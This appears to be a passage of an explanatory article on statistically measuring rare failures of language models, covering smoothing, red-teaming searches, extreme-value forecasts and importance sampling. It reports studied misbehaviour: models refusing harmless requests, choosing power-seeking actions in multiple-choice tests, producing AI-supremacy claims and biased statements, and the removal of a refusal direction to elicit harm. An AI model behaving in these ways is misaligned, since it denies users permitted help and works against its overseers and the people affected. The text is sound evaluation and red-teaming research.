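| Expected cases | True risk 1.5: estimate, detected | True risk 2: estimate, detected | True risk 3: estimate, detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03, 8% | 1.05, 30% | 1.31, 74% |
| 11 | 1.03, 12% | 1.07, 52% | 1.55, 98% |
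| 21 | 1.04, 22% | 1.12, 76% | 1.86, 100% |
| 54 | 1.05, 66% | 1.33, 100% | 2.35, 100% |

When a ward has 21 expected cases, a doubled risk appears on the map as 1.12 instead of 2, which hardly anyone would notice. The probability rule still detects it 76% of the time, while flagging between 3% and 10% of the normal wards in these scenarios. Reducing each ward to a single estimate hid much of the evidence in the data.

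Richardson and colleagues say that the rule is almost certain to detect a threefold risk with only five expected cases per ward. Their results support this for the four neighbouring wards (95%) but less so for the isolated ward (74%). In the smallest isolated ward, with 0.84 expected cases, the rule flagged a threefold risk only 8% of the time, about as often as it flagged a normal ward. A cell in the 960-cell example has only 0.05 expected failures at the normal rate, so the exceptional cell is detectable only because its rate is 40 times normal.

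A prior that allows for outliers might reduce the shrinkage. *Learning from a lot*, a review of empirical Bayes, reports the criticism that the method suits average cases better than extremes, and suggests mixtures or heavy-tailed priors as a remedy. Richardson and colleagues tried one of each, and the heavy-tailed prior usually made little difference. The mixture sorts wards into risk groups and can create a separate group for outliers. With 11 expected cases and a threefold risk, it raised the estimate for the isolated ward from 1.55 to 2.44. But with a doubled risk, the estimate was 1.07 under both models because the data weren't strong enough to justify a separate group. The mixture also made it difficult to set a detection rule. A rule that worked well for the isolated wards flagged about half of the normal wards in some scenarios with 20 groups.

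### Passing tests and untested combinations

An average can also hide which individual prompts fail. Wan and Wang (2026) examined this in *M³-Test*, using four models that answer questions about images. They took 1,500 questions from three benchmarks and made five kinds of change to the image, such as blur or compression, and five to the wording, such as typing errors or odd spacing, each at four strengths. This gave 20 versions of each question with only the image changed, 20 with only the wording changed, and 400 with both changed. Including the original, there were 441 versions of each question and about 2.6 million answers across the four models.

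The researchers then looked at the questions that a model answered correctly in the original version and in all 40 versions with a single change:

| Model | Questions that passed | Share of their joint tests failed | Share of questions that failed at least one joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 0.30% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.51% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.42% | 26% |

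For the two Qwen models, fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests failed, but more than a quarter of the questions had at least one failure. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when the researchers either blurred the image slightly or replaced a few letters in the question with similar-looking characters, but answered "brown" when they did both.

The percentages differ partly because each question has 400 chances to fail. If Qwen2.5-VL's failures had been spread randomly over the questions, about 87% of the questions would have failed at least once. Instead, the failures were concentrated in fewer questions, with about seven per affected question. A table with one average for each of the 400 conditions couldn't show this, because it would leave out which questions failed. The question is equivalent to a prompt attribute that wasn't recorded.

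The average rate is the better guide to how often users get a wrong answer, because a user sends one version of a question. To certify that the model handles a particular request reliably, an engineer needs the second percentage.

Testing the most severe combinations first still misses a substantial number of failures. Wan and Wang found that, of the questions that also passed the 25 tests with both changes at maximum strength, 14.1% failed another joint test for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% did for Qwen3-VL. When they instead used all 100 tests with equal strengths in the image and the wording, the shares fell to 8.1% and 7.1%. These tests miss failures partly because the researchers generated each strength separately, so a stronger set of typing errors may fall on different letters and leave the critical word intact.

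The order of testing matters when the budget is small. The researchers compared several orders by the share of affected questions they found within 25 joint tests per question:

| Order of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for all pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Most frequent failures in the other three models first | 80% | 80% |

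The covering arrays include every pair of levels, but the failures depended on particular combinations of all four attributes (the type and strength of each change). Ordering the tests by other models' results worked about as well as ordering them by the same model's failures on other images. Its advantage over starting with the strongest changes was clear for the Qwen models, smaller for LLaVA and uncertain for BLIP-2. Collecting those results takes more than 300,000 model calls, so an evaluator is unlikely to do it for one test, but the method makes sense for a developer that already has complete results for earlier models.

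Wan and Wang checked that the failures weren't mainly errors in running or grading the tests. When they reran every test that had produced a joint failure in the Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of matched tests that had originally passed failed when rerun. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, where a single grading error would change the result, and confirmed 57. The models are small (2.7 to 8 billion parameters) and the task is visual, so the percentages may not apply to large chat models. The study provides better evidence for the general finding that passing single tests and severe tests doesn't rule out failures on other combinations.

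### Why evaluators smooth anyway

Rare failures are also hard to find without smoothing. In disease maps simulated by Richardson and colleagues, raw estimates for wards with a normal risk ranged from 0 to 11. A health authority that investigated every high raw estimate would mostly be investigating chance variation. Richardson and colleagues therefore consider some conservatism desirable, though they warn that the smoothing method has very little power to detect most environmental risks.

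The direct estimates in the 960-cell example also give about 47 false alarms. Evaluators who distrust such noisy estimates may drop or merge small groups. Herlihy and colleagues developed their regression to avoid this practice.

Smoothing is also better at finding broad problems. If the model failed on 3% of all Hindi prompts instead of 1%, no single Hindi cell would stand out with only five answers per cell. A regression comparing 1,200 Hindi answers with 3,600 others would easily detect the difference. A smoothed table is a sensible basis for estimating typical rates and comparing attributes, but it is dangerous to treat it as a list of cells that are known to be safe.

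### Checking residuals and held-out cells

The simplest check compares each cell's results with the smoothed prediction. If the model predicts a failure rate *p* for a cell with *n* answers, the standardised residual is

(observed failures − *np*) / √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

A common rule is to investigate residuals above 2 or 3, but this doesn't work with so few expected failures. With a prediction of 1% and five answers, a single failure gives a residual of 4.3, so the rule would flag every cell with a failure. Exact probabilities are more informative. An ordinary cell has three or more failures in five answers about once in 100,000 tests, so the chance that any of the 959 ordinary cells does is about 1%. The exceptional cell does so 32% of the time. A cell with three or more failures is therefore almost certainly a real problem, but finding no such cell is only weak evidence that there isn't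 one.

Summing the residuals over related cells can reveal an interaction that affects many cells. Suppose the model failed on 5% of health questions in French and 1% of everything else. Each of the 48 French health cells would usually have no failures or one, but together they would have about 12, while the additive model predicts about six. Gelman and Price recommend a similar check for maps, where neighbouring areas with similar residuals suggest a missing explanatory variable. An evaluator can sort the residuals by anything not yet in the table, such as prompt length or who wrote the prompt, and record a new attribute if the failures cluster.

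Another check is to leave whole cells out of the fit and then predict them. This tests how well the fitted model predicts cells with no data, which matters when most of the table is empty. Ordinary cross-validation usually leaves out some answers from every cell, so it tests predictions only for cells that have data. Each held-out cell needs enough answers to show whether the prediction was right.

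Held-out cells provide good evidence about the table as a whole but not about its worst cell. If the model predicts 59 randomly chosen cells well, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it predicts fewer than 5% of all cells badly. In a table of 960 cells, that could still be as many as 47. If it predicts only one cell badly, the evaluator must check 912 of the 960 for a 95% chance of including that cell, which leaves only 48 to predict.

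### Reporting the chance of exceeding a limit

A pooled estimate below a limit doesn't mean that the cell is probably safe. Under the prior worth 50 answers, the chance that a cell's rate exceeds 5% is:

| Failures | Pooled estimate | Probability that the rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| no answers collected | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 0 of 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1 of 5 | 2.7% | 14% |
| 2 of 5 | 4.5% | 36% |
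| 3 of 5 | 6.4% | 61% |

If the exceptional cell fails two of its five tests, its pooled estimate is just under the limit, but there is more than a one-in-three chance that its true rate is over it. An evaluator who compares only pooled estimates with the limit would flag this cell only when it has three or more failures, which happens 32% of the time. Flagging every cell with at least a 10% chance of exceeding the limit would include it whenever it has at least one failure.

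These probabilities depend on the prior, which here makes a rate of 40% practically impossible. An evaluator should choose the cut-off based on what follows when a probability exceeds it, and a low cut-off is reasonable if the only consequence is a few more tests. Richardson and colleagues used a much higher cut-off, 80%, but their limit was the normal risk itself, and they expected most of the probability for a ward with a raised risk to lie above that limit.

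The table also shows why evaluators should mark untested cells. An untested cell and one with five clean answers get almost the same estimate and the same probability, so readers can't tell from either number whether a cell was tested. Printing the number of failures and the number of answers beside each estimate solves this. For maps, Gelman and Price suggest shading that indicates uncertainty, or a second map of standard deviations.

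### Retesting the cells with failures

The most direct remedy is to collect new answers from every cell that had a failure. In the 960-cell example, about 48 cells had one, and the exceptional cell is among them 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Collecting 20 new answers from each takes about 960 answers, a fifth of the original number. The exceptional cell averages eight failures in its 20 new answers, and an ordinary cell averages 0.2. If the evaluator reports every cell with at least three new failures, the exceptional cell is almost always reported if it is retested, and the chance of reporting at least one ordinary cell is only about 5%.

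The new answers should come from different prompts, and the evaluator should estimate the failure rate from these answers alone. Including the original answers would bias the estimate upward, because the evaluator chose the cells for having failures. If an ordinary cell had one failure in its first five answers, its measured failure rate over all 25 would average 4.8%, almost five times its true rate.

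A cell with no failures in its first five answers never reaches the retest. This rule excludes the exceptional cell in only 8% of tests, but it would exclude a cell with a 10% failure rate in 59%. Collecting more answers in the retest does not help detect the excluded cells.

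## Searching for rare failures and forecasting them

Two other approaches can find or predict failures that a fixed test and its retest both miss. In a search, the evaluator uses early results to decide which prompts to try next, and so can find failures that a random sample of the same size would probably miss. In a forecast, the evaluator uses the riskiest prompts in a small random sample to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger sample will be. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes exploring rare events from estimating their probability.

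### Searching over categories of prompts

Rahn and colleagues search for categories of prompts that lead a model to break a rule. They call this *abstractive red-teaming*, where red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke failures. A category is a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." In a table of attributes, it would fix some levels and leave the rest open. A category covers many prompts, so if a model often fails within it, some users will probably run into the failure. Searches for individual prompts tend to produce finely tuned wording that no user would send.

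The method needs three kinds of trained model. A *category generator* writes categories, and a *query generator* writes prompts that fit a given category. The researchers trained both on their 1.4 million public queries, using one to four of the descriptive sentences about each query as its category, so the two models roughly reproduce the mix of prompts in that data. The third kind is a scoring model, trained separately for each rule. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of exchanges and pick the worse violation, then trained the scoring model on those choices. The scores have no natural unit and can't be compared across rules.

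To score a category, the query generator writes *k* prompts, the tested model answers each one once, and the scores *r* of the answers are averaged:

category score = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ) / *k*.

Rahn and colleagues used *k* = 16 and tried two ways of finding categories with high scores.

The first is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. Training shifts the category generator towards categories that score well. The query generator stays fixed, which keeps the prompts realistic and varied. The researchers rewarded a category's highest score instead of its mean score, because this led to categories with better means.

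The second method keeps a pool of the five worst exchanges found so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads them and describes what the queries have in common, and this description becomes a new category. The query generator then writes 240 new queries, some from the full description, some from only part of it, and some from random categories. The five worst exchanges, old or new, form the next pool. Each search quickly settles in a region that depends on its starting queries, so the researchers ran 15 searches at once.

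Both methods work best when a partly correct category already does worse than average. The 960-cell example has such a trail, but it starts very faintly:

| Category | Cells included | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| French | 240 | 1.2% |
| French, health | 48 | 1.8% |
| French, health, urgent | 16 | 3.4% |
| French, health, urgent, list | 8 | 5.9% |
| French, health, urgent, list, parent | 2 | 20.5% |
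| All six levels | 1 | 40% |

Sixteen prompts are too few to distinguish the failure rates of the first few categories from the normal 1%. Starting from individual failures doesn't help much either, because only about one in 25 failures among random prompts comes from the exceptional cell, and the other 24 have nothing in common. A graded score could help if the model's answers in related cells are slightly worse without being failures. Otherwise, the search does hardly better than random sampling.

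### What the category search found

Rahn and colleagues used 12 principles from a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. For example, the assistant should not be sexist, support illegal behaviour or imply that it has a life history. They applied the method to seven models, three open ones and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. For a numerical comparison on four of these models, they gave each search 102,400 prompts and compared it with scoring random categories from the generator. The best category's mean score for GPT-4.1-Mini was:

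| Principle | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Alternating search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threats to humanity or support for AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for illegal behaviour | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Reinforcement learning and the alternating search both beat random sampling in every setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the only model tested numerically on all 12 principles, reinforcement learning found a higher-scoring category than the alternating search for 11 of them. The alternating search needed fewer prompts to find good categories.

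These scores are a poor guide to what innocent users would encounter, because the comparison allowed prompts that openly ask for bad behaviour. For instance, the best category that reinforcement learning found for abusiveness towards the user was more than ten sentences long and included explicit instructions to be rude. To find more surprising failures, the researchers added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to any prompt that asks for a violation too directly. With the filter, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 often reminisced about a childhood in China when asked in Chinese for a chatty essay about the Spring Festival. They didn't measure how much faster the filtered search was than random sampling.

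Some of the failures depend on interactions between attributes, which an additive regression would miss. For example, Rahn and colleagues report in a later summary that a question about the future of technology is far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if it is in Chinese and asks for a sequential list.

### Reweighting attributes with SURF

Murray and colleagues built a simpler search tool, SURF, to find ordinary behaviours that occur in the wrong context, such as refusing a harmless request. SURF draws from a fixed list of attributes instead of training a generator. The researchers extracted these attributes from the public training data of an open model, Tülu 3, and used the same list for every model, including those from companies that keep their training data private.

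The evaluator first writes a rubric that describes the unwanted behaviour. SURF then draws up to five attributes at random for each of about 360 prompts, and a language model writes prompts that have them. A judge model scores the answers from 0 to 100, with scores above 70 reserved for clear failures. The highest-scoring cases go into a buffer. Each attribute *a* then gets the weight

*w*(*a*) = sum of the scores of all cases in the buffer that have attribute *a*,

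and the next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights. Suppose the buffer holds an urgent French prompt with a score of 90, a French request for a list with 80, and an urgent prompt from a parent with 60. French gets a weight of 170, urgency 150, lists 80 and parents 60, so French makes up 37% of the next draws. Scores typically stop rising after 5 to 15 rounds.

Each weight belongs to a single attribute, so the weights don't record that French and urgency occurred together. The pair is still likely to come up again because both attributes have high weights. But an attribute missing from the buffer after the first round has a weight of zero, and that run never draws it again, which is a good reason to run several searches in parallel. The researchers usually ran 15.

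They collected the top 75 results for each model and behaviour. The table gives the share of those results that violated the rubric:

| Model | Unnecessary code | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |

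GPT-5.1's 100% means only that SURF could fill its list with refusals, not that the model refuses every harmless request. Opus 4.5's 1% could mean either that the model rarely refuses such requests or that SURF failed to find the ones the model does refuse.

The failures usually recurred when the prompts were reworded and run many times. Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. Average failure rates were mostly in the tens of per cent, only slightly below those of the original prompts. Wording can still matter a great deal. Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all of 20 attempts, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The failures also became much less common when the researchers added the system prompts (standing instructions) that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, so a rate measured without them may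 greatly overstate how often users of Anthropic's own app would see these failures.

### From a found failure to a failure rate

A search favours prompts that fail, and the evaluator usually doesn't know how much more often those prompts appear in the search than in ordinary use. A thousand failures could come from a model that fails constantly, or from a very good search of a model that fails once in a billion uses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make this criticism of automated red-teaming in general.

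The score of a found category is also biased upwards, for the same reason as the first results of a retested cell. A budget of 102,400 prompts covers 6,400 categories at 16 prompts each. If every category had a failure rate of 1%, about three of them would still show three or more failures, a measured rate of at least 19%.

New prompts remove this bias. After a search, Rahn and colleagues defined a specific violation and measured how often it occurred in a category of queries, generating a new query for nearly every answer. When asked in Russian to list a given number of disadvantages of Paris as experienced by tourists, Claude 3.5 Haiku made negative generalisations about migrants in 29.2% of its answers. This is a valid estimate of the rate for prompts from the query generator, not for prompts from real users.

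A category's contribution to the overall failure rate is its own failure rate multiplied by its deployment weight. Suppose a search finds the exceptional cell in the 960-cell example, and 80 of 200 new answers from that cell fail. If 20 of 10,000 randomly chosen real prompts belong to the cell, it accounts for 0.2% of use and adds 0.08 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Adding the contributions of non-overlapping categories gives an estimated minimum for the overall rate, since the search may have missed other categories. An unsuccessful search doesn't provide a maximum, but 299 clean answers to random prompts do.

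Some searches also estimate the probability of failure. Eshra and colleagues start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, and generate variations that are at least as severe, then repeat with a higher threshold. If each of two rounds keeps the worst tenth and 30% of the final prompts exceed the severity limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. But its prompts come from random points in another model's embedding space, not from users. The researchers present the results as a way to compare models under identical conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

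### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An evaluator can estimate failures too rare to appear in a test without searching for them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. One answer will almost certainly look safe whether a query fails once in 10,000 answers or once in a billion, but the elicitation probability distinguishes the two queries.

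The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, this implies that for high scores

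ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in *n* exceeds, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*.

Since *a* is negative, the score rises with *n*. In terms of probabilities, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this invented example, where the factor is 0.75:

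| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that about one query exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

Hardly any query in the test has even a 0.1% chance of failure, but the forecast is more alarming. The total risk can also be high when every query is fairly safe. If each of 10,000 independent queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

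### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecast with the real maximum. In most tests, they calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence directly from the model's word probabilities, because estimating tiny probabilities by repeated sampling would have taken a lot of computation.

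Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the sample, which makes −ln *p* log-normal. Typical queries therefore determine its forecast, while the Gumbel line uses only the riskiest ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Quantity forecast for dangerous substances | Gumbel line | Log-normal baseline |
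|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a fixed probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, although 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The Gumbel line was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This is a considerable advantage because forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence.

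A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling instead of a fixed sentence and counted any answer that contained a key term. When the larger set contained a query with an elicitation probability above 50% but the sample did not, the forecast predicted such a query 75% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers built system prompts by combining 21 domains, such as sales or medicine, with 15 tones, three levels of specificity and three degrees of reliance on examples. This gave 2,835 combinations, with 35 prompts for each. They forecast how often a system prompt would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 1.05 powers of ten, against 4.10 for the baseline. But the forecast pooled all the combinations, so it could indicate that some system prompts would lead to misaligned actions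 but not which domain or tone was responsible.

### Estimating very small probabilities for one query

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient way to estimate elicitation probabilities. It first shows that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the model was sampled 10,000 times on each.

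Their method is *importance sampling*. They create a less safe version of the model, sample from that, and correct for the difference:

estimated probability = (1/*k*) × Σ (probability of the answer in the original model / its probability in the unsafe version),

where the sum includes only the harmful answers among the *k* samples. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 5% in the unsafe version. The evaluator can expect to see it 50 times in 1,000 samples from the unsafe version. Each occurrence counts as 0.01/5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.01%, as it should be. A thousand samples from the original model would probably not include the answer at all.

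To make the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusal, which they partly remove while the model writes. If they removed too much, the unsafe version would write answers that the original almost never gives, and the estimates would be noisy. They therefore also blend in the original model's word probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

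The method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Direct sampling used 10,000 samples per request, and the comparison left out requests where none of those samples was harmful, so the comparison can't confirm the method's much smaller estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

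Importance sampling can fail when the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model produces, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls *under-coverage*. Most samples then miss that kind of failure, and the few that include it get very large weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and devote more of their computation to partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

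Estimates that take little compute also show how much risk varies within a cell. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the riskiest paraphrase. Most tables would put all 26 versions in the same cell. A few such prompts can account for nearly all of a cell's failure rate, and a test of five prompts per cell will usually miss them.

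### The worst of *n* queries

Angell and colleagues also calculate the probability that at least one of *n* new queries has an elicitation probability above a limit τ. If the queries are independent, the calculation is the same as for a run of clean answers:

P(worst of *n* queries is above τ) = 1 − P(one query is at or below τ)ⁿ.

If one query in 1,000 is above the limit, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries is above it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

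The researchers estimated the share of queries below the limit from 30% of the paraphrases, and the formula predicted the results for the other 70% well. This is a fairly easy test, because the random split puts versions of nearly every request in both parts. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the sample, so if no tested query is above the limit, it gives a probability of zero for any *n*. Jones and colleagues need the Gumbel assumption to predict beyond the highest observed value.

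### Cells that the sample or the search never reaches

Extrapolating along the Gumbel line can be accurate only if the riskiest queries in use come from the same population as the riskiest queries in the test. In the 960-cell example, suppose that the elicitation probability is exactly 1% for every prompt in an ordinary cell and 40% for every prompt in the exceptional cell. If the exceptional cell makes up 0.0045% of use, there is a 96% chance that 1,000 random queries include none from it. The ten highest probabilities are then all 1% and give no sign of a higher value. A million queries in use would include about 45 with a probability of 40%.

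Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that the forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in use. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of starting an answer with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested. The line may also fail when no kind of input is missing, because the true relationship can curve. They propose fine-tuning a model until its riskiest prompts follow the line, which makes the forecast more accurate but changes the model.

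Changes in use cause the same problem. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. If a developer adds document uploads after the test, half of the cells in the example are new. Malicious users may also change their requests once they learn what works. Separately, Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the sample size.

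A search doesn't need a representative sample, but it can't find prompts that its generator never produces. Rahn and colleagues trained their generator on the first message of public conversations, so it has not learned from failures that appear only after several turns. SURF also tests single messages, and it can't deliberately vary a feature that is missing from its attribute list. If neither generator produced a prompt with an attached document, neither search would find the exceptional cell, however much compute it used.

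### Using the results in the regression

Prompts found by a search shouldn't be added directly to the regression's data. In the 960-cell example, about 26 of the 2,400 answers to prompts with a document are failures, or 1.08%. Adding 100 failures from a search that concentrated on documents would raise this to 126 out of 2,500, or 5%, and the regression would overestimate the failure rate for prompts with documents in general.

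The search should instead change the regression's variables. Suppose it points to the exceptional cell. The evaluator can test the 14 cells that differ from it in one attribute, with 20 answers each. If they fail at the normal rate, they will show about three failures in total, which indicates that the problem occurs only when all six levels are combined. The evaluator then collects 200 new answers from the exceptional cell and adds an unpenalized variable for it. The cell's estimated failure rate is now about 40%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Its failures no longer distort the estimates for the other cells, so the additive regression's average mean squared error falls from 1.9 to about 0.3. If some of the neighbouring cells had also failed often, an interaction between fewer attributes would have been the better addition.

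A search can also suggest an attribute that nobody had recorded. A search with SURF showed that Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code in response to formal vocabulary. Murray and colleagues traced this to the training data, where the word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, with 85% of those uses in a single set of coding examples. An evaluator could label the existing prompts for formality and refit the regression without collecting new answers.

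Forecasts are less specific, but they can help an evaluator decide where to search. If the forecast is much worse for health prompts than for schoolwork prompts, the evaluator can devote more of the search to health. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing test queries. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast-based choice was right 79% of the time.
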